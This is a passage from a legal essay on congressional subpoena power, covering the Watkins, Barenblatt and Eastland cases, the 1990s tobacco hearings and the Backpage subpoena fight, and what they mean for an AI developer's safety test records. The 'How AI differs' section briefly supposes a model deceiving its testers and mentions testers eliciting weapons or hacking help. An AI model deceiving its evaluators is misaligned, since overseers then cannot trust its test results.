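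Barenblatt also claimed that nobody had explained to him why the questions were pertinent. He had brought a long memorandum of constitutional objections to the hearing, in which he wrote that he "might wish to" challenge pertinence. Harlan held that this only warned of a possible objection and did not count as one. In any case, the subject was obvious, because the chairman had announced an inquiry into Communism in education and Barenblatt had been in the room when the previous witness named him as a former member of the Michigan club. A company that sends a committee a general protest about overreach may therefore get no explanation and have no ground to complain later. Before refusing, it needs to say which request it thinks is not pertinent.

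Harlan then considered whether the First Amendment protected Barenblatt's silence. He held that the First Amendment, unlike a proper claim of the privilege against self-incrimination, does not always allow a witness to refuse to answer, so courts must weigh the private interest against the public one in each case. He counted the nation's right of "self-preservation" on the public side, because Congress had found that the Communist Party aimed to overthrow the government by violence. He saw no sign that the subcommittee wanted to pillory witnesses, or that it had called Barenblatt without reason to think he knew anything useful. He distinguished *Sweezy v. New Hampshire* (1957), where a state investigator had asked a man with no known Communist ties about the contents of a university lecture.

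Justice Hugo Black, in dissent, thought that judges should not balance away a right that the Constitution states without exceptions. He also argued that Harlan had weighed the interests unfairly by setting the survival of the country against one man's wish to keep quiet. Black wrote that Harlan should instead have counted, on Barenblatt's side, the interest of the whole people in being able to join organizations and make political "mistakes" without suffering for it later. This second objection is strong even for someone who accepts balancing, because the result depends heavily on how broadly a judge describes each interest.

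The Court came closer to Black's view in *Gibson v. Florida Legislative Investigation Committee* (1963). A state committee wanted the president of the NAACP's Miami branch to check the branch's membership records for suspected Communists. The Court held that a legislature that intrudes on political association must show a substantial relation between the information it seeks and a compelling interest. Florida had not shown that relation because it had no real evidence linking the branch to the Communist Party.

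Almost none of this protects a log of how a model behaved in a test, because the log doesn't reveal anyone's politics. A committee would need a much better reason to demand a list of the employees who belong to an advocacy group. Backpage, a classified-advertising website, later tried a First Amendment defense based on its own publishing decisions.

### Suing the committee

Watkins and Barenblatt raised their objections as defendants. A company would much rather raise them with a judge before it has broken any law. A small antiwar nonprofit tried to do that in 1970.

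The United States Servicemen's Fund ran coffeehouses near military bases and helped publish underground newspapers for soldiers. The Senate Subcommittee on Internal Security wanted to know who paid for them. On 28 May 1970 its chairman, James Eastland, signed a subpoena ordering the bank that held the Fund's account to hand over the records within a week. The Fund sued the senators, their chief counsel and the bank. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Fund claimed that the subcommittee's "sole purpose" was to expose unpopular beliefs, and that donors would withdraw their support if the bank complied.

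In *United States Servicemen's Fund v. Eastland*, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the Fund and decided that courts may interfere with a congressional subpoena when a group has no other way to protect its freedom of association. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975). Chief Justice Warren Burger started from the Speech or Debate Clause, under which members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" about their legislative acts. He read the protection as absolute and as covering injunctions as well as damages, because a lawsuit takes up legislators' time even if they win.

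The case then depended on whether the subpoena was a legislative act. Burger, relying on *McGrain*, held that it was. The Senate had told the subcommittee to study how a 1950 internal security law was working, and Congress could legislate on the funding of activities that might damage military morale. The holding ended the suit against the senators and also against their chief counsel, although in *Kilbourn* the sergeant-at-arms who carried out the House's order had not been immune.

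Burger did not examine whether the Fund was right about the subcommittee's purpose. "We do not look to the motives alleged to have prompted it," he wrote of a congressional act. One reason, which Harlan had given in *Barenblatt*, is that voters, not judges, should deal with legislators who use a lawful power for bad ends. A practical reason is that a court trying to establish a senator's motives would have to question the senator, which the Clause forbids.

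Burger also held that a committee can investigate without working toward a bill or being able to predict the result. He compared investigation to research, which often produces nothing useful.

The First Amendment claim failed because the Fund was suing to stop Congress from acting, and in such a suit the Speech or Debate Clause did not allow the Court to balance the interests on each side. Burger explained in a footnote that the balancing in *Watkins* and *Barenblatt* belonged to criminal cases, in which witnesses were defending themselves. The same objection can therefore succeed as a defense to a prosecution but fail as the basis for a lawsuit.

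### Refusing in order to be heard

After *Eastland*, a company that thinks a subpoena is invalid can object, negotiate, and ask the committee to withdraw or narrow it. If the committee insists, the company usually has to refuse to comply to get a court ruling, without knowing whether the chamber will drop the matter, sue or seek a prosecution. As a result, many doubtful subpoenas probably never reach a judge.

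Delay can help the company, though. Burger complained that the Fund's lawsuit had frustrated the inquiry for nearly five years. The Senate's subpoena was still in force after that time because the Senate, unlike the House, is a continuing body. The Court noted that related House subpoenas appeared to have expired during the case. A House committee that subpoenas a developer in early 2027 has less than two years before that Congress ends.

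The position changes if the committee subpoenas a third party for the documents. The Fund could not refuse to comply, because the subpoena was addressed to its bank, and the bank had no reason to risk contempt for a customer. Burger accepted in another footnote that a court could hear such a case at the outset, at least to check that the inquiry had a legislative purpose. Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by two colleagues, went further in a separate opinion. He agreed that the Clause protected the senators, but did not think it shielded the subpoena itself from every challenge by someone who could not refuse to comply.

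An AI developer could be in the same position. Its cloud provider, its auditors and the outside firms that test its models all hold some of its records, and a committee might prefer to subpoena one of them rather than the developer. The developer could sue the record holder to stop it from complying. A court would be more likely to hear that suit than one against the committee, but *Eastland* suggests that the court's review might be brief.

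### First Choice and the donors

On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court decided a case that seems at first to offer companies a way around these obstacles. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centers, for information that included its donors' identities. As Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, the justices held unanimously that the subpoena had injured the group even before any court enforced it, because it would deter people from donating. That injury gave First Choice standing, meaning it had enough at stake to sue in federal court.

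Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that such demands chill association even when only officials would see the names, according to Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026). He compared New Jersey's demand with Alabama's attempt in the 1950s to make the NAACP identify its members. But the Court did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful. Even Americans United for Life's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), which celebrates the result, calls the question before the justices narrow and procedural and expects the constitutional challenge to continue in the lower courts.

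*First Choice* does not remove the obstacle in *Eastland*. The Servicemen's Fund lost because the Speech or Debate Clause protected the senators and the lawyer it sued, and that clause does not protect a state attorney general. An organization that sued a congressional committee today could cite *First Choice* to show injury, but it would still lose because the committee is immune. Long before *First Choice*, Nagy suggested in *A New Rule on Obtaining Membership Information*, a law review note on *Eastland* that the University of Nebraska put online in 2015, that the First Amendment might now protect people better from state legislators than from Congress, the body it names.

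*First Choice* could still help in a case against a bank or another record holder, or as part of a defense to contempt. In either setting, a committee might argue that it would keep the names confidential, and Gorsuch's reasoning is a good answer to that argument. But his reasoning is about donors and members, so it helps a developer very little if the committee wants test results.

### Does the ban on exposure restrain anyone?

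Warren said in Watkins that Congress may not expose people for the sake of exposure, and Burger said in Eastland that courts will not ask why a committee issued a subpoena. If judges ignore motive, it is hard to see how anyone could prove that a committee wanted only exposure.

The two opinions conflict less than this suggests, because Warren also refused to examine motive. Watkins had collected reports in which the Un-American Activities Committee described exposure as its job, including one that called informing the American people the committee's "real purpose". Warren found the collection impressive but declined to act on it, writing that members' motives alone "would not vitiate an investigation" that served the chamber's legislative purpose. He was distinguishing what members want from what Congress could do with the information, which may be useful even when a chairman is seeking headlines.

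Read that way, the ban seems to cover only inquiries that could serve no legislative end, which *Kilbourn* had already forbidden. Mendoza, in an old *Philippine Law Journal* article that went online in 2025, argued that courts use "legislative purpose" more to announce a result than to reach one, and that the test had not adequately protected individual rights. Justice William Douglas, who had joined Warren's opinion, later wrote that its promise "was not kept" (quoted in Infoplease, *Watkins v. United States (1957)*).

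Black's dissent in *Barenblatt* contains the best evidence for this view. Harlan had used the committee's reports to show that the House wanted it to investigate education, but he gave no weight to other reports that showed the committee trying to shame people and get them fired. Black noted that by 1949 the committee had indexed some 335,000 names of people who had signed petitions it considered Communist. Drafting a bill could not have required all of them. In *Wilkinson v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court again refused to examine the committee's motives when a witness said it had summoned him only because he opposed its existence.

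These decisions also weaken an argument that *McGrain* seemed to leave open, that a committee loses the presumption of a legislative purpose if it openly declares an unlawful one. The Un-American Activities Committee came about as close to such a declaration as any committee is likely to, and the Court still presumed a legislative purpose. Courts will probably also presume one when a committee chair promises on television to expose an AI company.

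Yet witnesses kept winning on other grounds. Rumely, Watkins, Gojack and Yellin all escaped punishment, though the Court did not find in any of their cases that Congress had an illegitimate purpose. *Deutch v. United States* (1961) is perhaps the clearest example. The government said that the subcommittee had been investigating Communists in the Albany area, chiefly in labor unions, but the subcommittee had asked Bernhard Deutch about a group of students at Cornell University, well over a hundred miles away. The Court reversed his conviction because the government had not proved that the questions were pertinent. A committee that only wants to expose people will often have trouble with this requirement, since it has to name a subject and then connect each question to it. On this view, courts enforce the legislative-purpose limit through the rules on pertinence and authorization, so they don't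 have to accuse Congress of bad faith.

This second view fits the results better, but it shouldn't encourage a developer too much. All of these witnesses were defendants in criminal cases, where prosecutors have to prove pertinence beyond a reasonable doubt. A judge deciding only whether to order compliance may require less proof. A committee that plans its inquiry carefully can also avoid most of the mistakes that freed these witnesses.

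The rules are most useful against requests at the edge of an inquiry. Suppose a committee is investigating whether developers test their models adequately before release. It would hardly need to explain why it wants the test results. If it also demanded the name of every employee who had objected to a release, the developer could ask what the names would add to the objections themselves. The committee might have a good reason, such as wanting to interview those employees, but it would have to state that reason for anyone to be convicted of refusing.

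## The tobacco inquiry of the 1990s: internal safety research, trade secrets and privilege

Most of the witnesses in the pertinence cases were trying to keep their politics private. A committee that subpoenaed an AI developer's test results would be seeking a company's private research on the dangers of its own product. The closest precedent is the House inquiry into cigarettes that Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, led in 1993 and 1994. When a cigarette maker went to court over its dispute with Congress, it argued about confidentiality and did not challenge the inquiry's legislative purpose. An AI developer might well make the same choice.

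### What the cigarette makers knew

Waxman chaired the House subcommittee on health, which began hearings on tobacco in July 1993. In March 1994 David Kessler, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told the subcommittee that his agency was reconsidering whether cigarettes were drugs. The answer depended partly on whether the manufacturers intended nicotine to affect the body, and the agency had mostly lacked evidence of that intent. "We seek guidance from the Congress," Kessler testified. The inquiry therefore had a very clear legislative purpose, and the best evidence of the companies' intent was in their own files.

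On 14 April the chief executives of seven tobacco companies testified together. All seven said they did not believe nicotine was addictive, according to PBS's *Nicotine and Tobacco*, a transcript of the hearing. The Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994) reported that they also denied raising nicotine levels and said they were not persuaded that smoking caused lung cancer. Representative Mike Synar said that a Philip Morris scientist had found in 1983 that nicotine appeared addictive. William Campbell, the company's president, replied that the company had a right not to publish the study. The Roanoke Times reported that Synar and Waxman then demanded all the companies' studies and research notes.

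The executives may not have been under subpoena. *Cartoonists Take Up Smoking*, an online exhibition by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, states that they were, but in PBS's transcript the head of Lorillard mentions only a letter from Waxman announcing the hearing.

The most damaging evidence came from a leak. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, had copied confidential papers while helping defend Brown & Williamson, one of the seven companies, against smokers' lawsuits. In 1993 a Kentucky court ordered him to surrender the copies and not to discuss them. But some reached Congress through Richard Scruggs, a plaintiffs' lawyer, as Judge Laurence Silberman recounted in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Williams* (1995). In early May 1994 Waxman wrote to Brown & Williamson that his subcommittee had "recently learned" of its 1960s research on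 how nicotine acts on the body, and asked for the results.

The *New York Times* began publishing stories about the papers on 7 May. In one of the papers, from 1963, the company's general counsel had written that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Three weeks before the first stories appeared, the company's chief executive had sworn that he believed nicotine was not addictive.

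Doctors learned little about smoking from the papers, because the surgeon general had already concluded that it caused lung cancer, in 1964, and that nicotine was addictive, in 1988. The papers showed that companies had privately reached some of the same conclusions much earlier. Other records concerned the companies' intent. In a 1995 House floor speech, reproduced on GovInfo, Waxman described how Philip Morris researchers had spent the 1970s looking for the best ratio of nicotine to tar in a low-tar cigarette, although industry officials had long maintained that the ratio was fixed.

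Waxman was speaking from the floor because he had lost his chairmanship after Republicans won the House in November 1994. The House Commerce Committee called five chief executives back in January 1998. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids pointed out in *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998) that the executives by then faced leaked documents and admissions by Liggett, a smaller rival. They now conceded that nicotine was addictive in the current sense of the word.

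The FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, relying heavily on the companies' own records, but in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given it that authority. Congress granted it in June 2009, in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The act also requires manufacturers to give the FDA their new documents on the health effects of their products, so part of what Waxman and Synar had demanded at a hearing became a standing legal duty. Nobody in 1994 could have shown that the inquiry would lead to this law fifteen years later, which is a good practical argument for the rule in *Eastland* that a committee need not be able to predict the result of its work.

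### Subpoenaing the congressmen

In May 1994, Brown & Williamson responded to the leak by obtaining subpoenas from a court in Washington against Waxman and Ron Wyden, another member of the subcommittee. A federal judge, Harold Greene, quashed them in *Maddox v. Williams* (1994), and the D.C. Circuit agreed with the result in 1995.

Brown & Williamson asked only to inspect and copy its papers, not to have them returned, and this weakened its case. Silberman was willing to assume that the papers were stolen and covered by attorney-client privilege. He held that the Speech or Debate Clause still lets Congress use material that someone else obtained unlawfully, and protects its files from private litigants. A company that could see which papers a committee held would learn something about the committee's plans. Brown & Williamson said it needed copies to prove its damages against Williams and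 to preserve its privilege, but Silberman could not see how copying would help with either.

Waxman and Wyden wanted a broader ruling that a company had no recourse once its papers reached Congress, unless the members had themselves violated the Constitution to get them. Silberman was "not prepared to accept that argument". He imagined a thief giving a committee the psychiatric records of an unpopular person under investigation, and doubted that Congress could keep them. He left open whether a rightful owner could recover stolen papers, and whether Congress could use privileged papers as freely as any others.

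The D.C. Circuit has since made recovery look less likely. In 2017, in a case about the website Backpage, it cited Silberman's decision for the rule that courts may not order a committee to return, destroy or refrain from publishing subpoenaed documents (excerpted in the Levin Center's *Backpage.com Case Key Excerpts from 2017 Appeals Court Opinion*, 2020). A developer therefore has to protect a document before handing it over.

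### Suing after publication

A company may still have a claim against someone who distributes its documents too widely. *Doe v. McMillan* (1973) concerned a House committee's report on public schools in Washington, D.C., which reproduced absence lists, test papers and disciplinary records that named the children. When parents sued, the Supreme Court held that the committee's members and staff were immune for gathering the material and for voting to publish it. The officials who printed and distributed the report were not immune if they had distributed it more widely than Congress's legislative work required.

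That limit did not help the parents, because the courts eventually found that the distribution had not exceeded it. A judge first dismissed their suit, *Doe v. McMillan*, in January 1971, and it was back before Judge John Pratt in 1974.

Members of Congress also lose their immunity when they repeat material outside the legislative process, for example in a newsletter to constituents. But a member can read a company's memo aloud on the House floor without any risk of a lawsuit. An anonymous leak by a committee aide is unprotected in theory, but the company would have to identify the aide. By then, competitors or people who want to misuse a model would already have the information.

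### Trade secrets held by an agency

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because its owner keeps it confidential. Much of what a developer knows about testing its models could qualify. Trade secrecy does not automatically defeat a congressional subpoena. The D.C. Circuit explained much of the reasoning in cases where Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for trade secrets that companies had given the agency.

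The first was the D.C. Circuit's *Ashland Oil, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1976). Representative John Moss wanted Ashland's estimates of its natural gas reserves on federal land, which everyone accepted were a trade secret. When he asked as an individual member, the FTC treated his letter as a public-records request and refused. He wrote again three weeks later as chairman of a subcommittee, and the agency agreed to provide the estimates. Ashland sued, relying on a statute that forbade the FTC to make trade secrets public. It lost because it had not shown that the secrets would become public if a subcommittee received them. The judges said courts must presume that committees act responsibly, but did not decide what would happen if a committee plainly intended to publish.

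A Senate subcommittee was considering a bill to keep oil companies out of other fuel businesses, and wanted data that Exxon and two other companies had given the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about their uranium holdings. The companies asked the court to require ten days' notice before any transfer and a promise that the subcommittee would release nothing without a majority vote. In *Exxon Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1978), Judge George MacKinnon refused both requests. He thought that a compulsory delay might be unconstitutional and that judges should not write a committee's voting rules. But he did require the FTC to warn Congress that the material was confidential, and to release trade secrets only in response to a subpoena or a formal committee request.

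In a later dispute over insulation makers' records, a trial judge ordered the FTC to tell the companies immediately of any congressional request and to check that the request followed Congress's rules. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corporation* (1980), Judge Edward Tamm struck out both conditions. The agency had already promised ten days' notice where possible, which he considered enough.

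The rule also applies to agencies other than the FTC. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets from the public, but Covington (2022) advises companies that agencies cannot use that exemption against Congress. If a developer gives test results to a federal agency, a committee may therefore be able to get them from the agency. The developer might have very little warning, since two of the companies in *Exxon* had 23 hours. It would also have no subpoena to contest, because the subpoena would not be addressed to it. An administration hostile to the committee might refuse to hand over the results, but the developer would not control that decision.

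### Who decides what is privileged

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. The related work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. Courts developed both, and Congress has long maintained that judge-made rules cannot limit its constitutional power to investigate. The House Science Committee's rules allow such claims only "at the discretion of the Chair, subject to appeal to the Committee", as King & Spalding's *Quite a Privilege* (2026) notes. In 1857 the House refused to bind itself to honor attorney-client privilege, and a 1986 bill that would have bound it never got out of subcommittee.

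Companies can now reply by citing *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), in which the Supreme Court remarked that recipients of congressional subpoenas "have long been understood" to keep common-law privileges. In July 2026 Judge Patricia Millett (2026) repeated the point for the D.C. Circuit in *United States of America v. Peter K. Navarro*. But neither court had to decide it. Navarro, a former White House aide, had claimed executive privilege, which belongs to the President and which a company cannot claim. In 2023 a federal judge in New York read the *Mazars* remark narrowly, to mean that a witness may raise a privilege and the committee may overrule it. In *Congressional Subpoenas*, Armstrong, Hariharan and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, consider the question unsettled.

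In 1998 the House Commerce Committee subpoenaed some 39,000 documents that the tobacco companies had been withholding as privileged from the state of Minnesota, which was suing them. The Minnesota courts had already ordered the companies to hand over the documents in that case. After the Supreme Court declined to intervene, the companies also gave them to the committee, which published them online in April.

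Privilege could matter a great deal after an accident with an AI model. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, advises companies to have their lawyers hire and direct outside forensic experts to strengthen a claim of privilege. If a developer follows that advice, its most candid account of what went wrong may be in a lawyer's report. But facts do not become privileged because a lawyer has collected them, so a committee could request the system logs or question the engineers who read them without seeking the report.

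### The usual bargain

Committees and companies nearly always settle these disputes themselves. Committees usually honor privilege claims and often accept a briefing or other documents instead. They may also let a company black out irrelevant passages. For more sensitive papers, the company can set up a reading room where committee staff may read the originals but not copy them. Witnesses can testify in closed session, and House rules then forbid release of the evidence without the committee's consent. A company facing a very broad request can also offer to deliver the most relevant records first, hoping the committee will lose interest in the rest.

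If a company hands Congress a privileged document, its other opponents may argue that it has waived the privilege altogether. King & Spalding advises companies to keep a record that Congress compelled them to produce the document. In the 1990s President Clinton and Hillary Clinton gave a Senate committee notes of a meeting with their lawyers, but only after the committee agreed that they were not waiving privilege. That agreement did not bind anyone else, but it was useful evidence that the Clintons had not meant to waive the privilege.

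All these arrangements depend on trust, because a judge will probably not stop a committee that breaks its word and publishes. The reading room is the safest for the company, since the committee never possesses the document. But it is slow, and staff who can't take copies may struggle to question a witness about a long technical record. Committees have reason to refuse it for ordinary business papers.

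### How AI differs

AI developers, like the cigarette makers, know more about their products' dangers than legislators do, and have a financial interest in how others see those dangers. But by 1994 outside scientists had established that cigarettes killed people, so investigators could check a company's memos against that finding. Researchers still disagree about what many AI tests mean. A model that deceives its testers in an artificial setting may or may not deceive a customer. An AI developer's internal memo predicting disaster might be right, or it might record one employee's view that colleagues had good reasons to reject.

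A committee that looked for the AI equivalent of the 1963 memo would therefore risk misreading what it found. It would learn more by asking how a developer tested a model and why the developer considered the results good enough. The uncertainty does not weaken the legislative purpose, since Congress may want to require better tests.

Publishing AI safety records is also more dangerous than publishing the leaked tobacco papers, which hurt the companies but couldn't be used to hurt anyone else. A full record of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon, or to break into a computer network, might be useful to an attacker. Under *Ashland Oil* and *Exxon*, courts must presume that committees will be careful, and a developer can't get a judge to check this in advance. The developer has a strong case for asking a committee to read such records in a secure room, but a much weaker one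 for withholding them altogether or for seeking the same treatment for a memo that is merely embarrassing.

### Employees who bring the evidence

A leak can make a subpoena more precise. Once Waxman knew that Brown & Williamson had studied nicotine in the 1960s, he could ask for those specific studies, and a company would struggle to argue that such a request was not pertinent. Employees can also explain what records mean. Victor DeNoble, the scientist behind the 1983 Philip Morris study, testified to the subcommittee two weeks after the executives did, once the company had released him from a confidentiality agreement.

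Congress's immunity does not extend to its informants. The committee could use Williams's copies, but he still faced the law firm's lawsuit and a court order to keep silent. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. But an AI employee may be worried about a model that breaks no law, and many of the dangers Congress might want to legislate about involve no violation of current law.

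The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is meant to fill this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) page records its referral to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill would let employees report security flaws and safety failures to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026), a guide to pending bills. An employee whose company retaliated could win reinstatement and double back pay. Grassley's office argued in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that severance and nondisclosure agreements at AI companies were discouraging people from coming forward, and reported that 22 groups had endorsed the bill.

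The Senate took no action on the bill between its referral and June 2026. If Congress does not pass it before 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

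## Backpage: a technology company resists a subpoena for its internal practices

A Senate subcommittee wanted records of how Backpage, an online classified-advertising company, screened advertisements for sex trafficking. In 2016, Backpage challenged the subcommittee's legislative purpose in court, which Brown & Williamson had never done over Congress's study of nicotine. It also raised almost every other objection available to a private business. The judge answered the objections one by one, and her opinion is the closest thing to a ruling on an AI developer's safety records, although a higher court later vacated it.

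### From 41 categories to three

Backpage called itself the second-largest classified-advertising website in the United States. Besides cars and apartments, its users advertised escorts and "body rubs" in an adult section. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, led by the Republican Rob Portman and the Democrat Claire McCaskill, suspected that traffickers were using the section to sell children and coerced adults. Backpage replied that it "moderated" advertisements, using staff and software to screen them and remove illegal ones. The subcommittee wanted to know how this worked in practice.

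According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer*, subcommittee staff interviewed Backpage's general counsel in June 2015 and reported that she could not or did not answer several critical questions. The company ignored their written follow-up. On 7 July the subcommittee subpoenaed 41 categories of documents, ranging from moderation to corporate structure. Backpage objected to the entire subpoena under the First Amendment.

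On 1 October the subcommittee withdrew that subpoena and sent a new one, with eight categories, to the chief executive, Carl Ferrer. It told him to black out users' personal details and to list any documents he was withholding as privileged. The later lawsuit concerned only three of the eight categories:

- documents about reviewing, blocking, deleting or editing adult advertisements, whether by staff or by software
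- documents about limits on what users could post, including the company's "Banned Terms List"
- documents about how the company verified, blocked or flagged user accounts

In November Ferrer produced more than 16,800 pages, but some 16,300 of them were copies of the company's responses to police subpoenas. On the three disputed categories he produced 65 pages, 21 of which were already public. His lawyers argued that even making him search for the rest would be unconstitutional. He also didn't attend a hearing on 19 November, so the senators held it in front of an empty chair. Inside Political Law's *The Senate's District Court Win in the Backpage Subpoena Fight* (2016) called this a rarity.

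On 17 March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue Ferrer under a statute that lets it ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena. In its brief, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2016) counted only five earlier uses of the statute in almost forty years. Because the Senate had brought the suit, Ferrer could raise objections that *Eastland* had barred the Servicemen's Fund from raising against senators. But the statute allowed the judge only to enforce the subpoena as the subcommittee presented it or to decline.

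### The legislative purpose

Much of the dispute concerned Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Congress had hoped this protection would encourage websites to police themselves. The subcommittee told the court that Backpage's records would help senators decide whether to change Section 230.

Ferrer's lawyers objected that this purpose had come too late. *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to Application* (Ross, Brand and Corn-Revere, 2016) states that neither the Senate's authorizing resolution nor the subpoena and its cover letter had mentioned Section 230. The lawyers relied on *Rumely*, in which the Supreme Court refused to let the House enlarge a committee's authority after a witness had refused to answer. They also argued that if a general power to investigate organized crime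 was enough, the subcommittee could demand any document in the country.

Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected these arguments on 5 August 2016. The Senate had authorized the subcommittee to study organized crime in interstate commerce and any other lawlessness that affected national health, welfare or safety, which clearly covered online sex trafficking. Congress had already legislated on the subject. A federal appeals court had recently ruled that Section 230 protected Backpage from a suit by trafficking victims, remarking that the remedy was "through legislation, not through litigation".

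The complaint about timing was also wrong on the facts. In August 2015 the subcommittee had written to Backpage that its findings might inform laws on trafficking, money laundering and telecommunications, and in November it had mentioned the Communications Decency Act when it overruled Ferrer's objections. Collyer added that a committee forced to sue can prove its authority "howsoever it chooses". If she meant that a committee may first state its purpose in court, that is hard to reconcile with *Rumely*, at least in a criminal case. She did not have to decide the question, because the subcommittee's letters had already stated a purpose. A committee can avoid this argument with an AI developer by using its first letter to name the laws it is considering.

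Ferrer had unusually good evidence of hostility. Portman had written on Twitter that Backpage "essentially sells human beings" and that he was "going after them". Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, had been pressing credit card companies to stop serving Backpage, a campaign that an appeals court later found unconstitutional. According to Ross and colleagues, subcommittee staff had repeatedly conferred with Dart's office. When the card companies gave in, the staff wrote "What a development!" and arranged a call to hear how it had happened. One of the sheriff's aides said his "dream scenario" was seeing Backpage's founders dragged before a Senate committee.

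None of this affected the result. Collyer followed *Watkins* and *Barenblatt* and refused to examine the senators' motives, because the inquiry served a legislative purpose.

### Did the records bear on a law?

The subcommittee gave the court the kind of explanation of pertinence that Chief Justice Warren had asked for in *Watkins*. Moderation records would show whether Section 230 was encouraging websites to screen for trafficking, which methods worked, and how much it would cost companies if Congress required them. Editing records mattered because Section 230 protects a website that hosts other people's content but not one that helps create it, and courts were struggling to decide whether editing an advertisement counted as helping to create it. Senators could hardly revise that rule without knowing how websites edited advertisements before publishing them.

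The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also pointed out that Section 230 had blocked state laws against websites like Backpage. Congress had in effect reserved the regulation of such websites for itself, which gave it more reason to find out how Section 230 was working.

Ferrer's lawyers had weakened their own position in a November 2015 letter by writing that they had tried to include the documents "most relevant to the Subcommittee's professed inquiry" into possible trafficking legislation. Collyer took this as proof that Backpage knew what the inquiry was about. A company that selects documents for their relevance to an inquiry will have difficulty claiming later that nobody explained the subject.

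### Editing as a form of speech

Backpage focused mainly on the First Amendment. Its lawyers argued that deciding which advertisements to publish, and in what form, was an editorial judgment like a newspaper's. They thought it made little difference that the subpoena did not cover users' names. They argued that if a committee demanded six years of the NAACP's internal policies and staff e-mails, it would harm free expression even if it let the NAACP withhold its membership lists.

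Their main precedent was *Bursey v. United States* (1972), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, limited a grand jury's questions to journalists about the internal workings of the *Black Panther* newspaper. The government had to show that its need for the information was immediate and substantial, that the information was substantially connected to an overriding interest, and that there was no less drastic way to get it.

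Collyer first reasoned that looking through one's own files does not restrict anyone's speech, so Ferrer had to search for the documents and list the ones he thought the First Amendment protected. He had done neither. The journalists in *Bursey* had objected to particular questions, which let the judges weigh each one. Ferrer's lawyers had cited the *Bursey* test in a footnote, but Collyer found that they had not tried to balance the company's interests against the subcommittee's. She balanced them herself and concluded that any effect on speech was "incidental and minimal", while the information was highly relevant to a serious problem. She also noted that the First Amendment does not protect an offer to sell sex with a minor, so it might not protect a decision to edit such an offer.

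Just Security's *Judicial Enforcement of a Senate Subpoena of Backpage.com* described the subcommittee's case as seemingly "unassailable" on the facts as Collyer presented them, but still identified a tension between congressional oversight and civil liberties. With different facts, Collyer would have had a much harder case, for example if the company had searched its files and explained document by document what it was withholding. The law has also moved somewhat in Backpage's direction. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that social media companies engage in protected expression when they choose which posts to display and how.

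### How broad is too broad?

Ferrer's lawyers also complained that the subpoena would cover almost every e-mail Backpage's moderators had sent in six years. The leading decision on the breadth of congressional subpoenas is *McPhaul v. United States* (1960), which arose from another hearing of the Un-American Activities Committee.

The committee believed that Arthur McPhaul was executive secretary of the Civil Rights Congress, which the Attorney General had declared subversive. It ordered him to appear in Detroit in February 1952 with "all records, correspondence and memoranda" about the group's organization, affiliations, and all the money it had received or spent. McPhaul cited the Fifth Amendment and refused to produce the records. He received nine months in prison and a $500 fine.

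The U.S. Supreme Court upheld McPhaul's conviction five to four. Justice Charles Whittaker wrote that whether a subpoena is too broad depends on "the nature, purposes and scope of the inquiry". The committee was investigating the extent and character of Communist activity in Detroit, a large subject, so it could ask for a wide range of papers. It didn't have to name particular documents, because an outsider can't know what an organization keeps in its files. It only had to describe the subjects clearly enough for McPhaul to select the right papers.

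Whittaker took this approach from *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), a case about an agency's subpoena to a newspaper company. The U.S. Supreme Court had concluded in that case that the Fourth Amendment, if it applied to such demands at all, protected corporate records only against requests that were too indefinite or broad.

McPhaul's Fifth Amendment claim failed because the privilege against self-incrimination does not cover records a person holds for an organization. A chief executive therefore can't use it to withhold the company's test reports, even if he can use it to avoid answering questions about himself. Whittaker also held that a witness who finds a subpoena unclear, burdensome or partly irrelevant must tell the committee, so that it can fix the problem. Justice William Douglas, writing for the four dissenters, objected that nobody had proved McPhaul held any position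 in the group or had its records. The government was relying on his failure to deny it.

*McPhaul* and *Watkins* together create a trade-off for committees. A committee that announces a narrow subject can easily explain why its questions are pertinent, but it can't justify requesting as many documents. If it announces an investigation of "AI safety" in general, it can request more, but it will have more trouble connecting each request to something Congress might do.

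On breadth, Collyer cited *FTC v. Texaco* (1977) rather than *McPhaul*. In *Texaco*, the D.C. Circuit held that the recipient must show that a subpoena is unreasonable, and that this is difficult when the purpose is lawful and the documents are relevant. Ferrer had never estimated how many documents the three categories covered, although his company had identified millions of pages for another category. He had also not accepted the subcommittee's offer to agree on search terms or limit the search to certain employees. Collyer also read the request more narrowly than he did, as covering only messages about screening.

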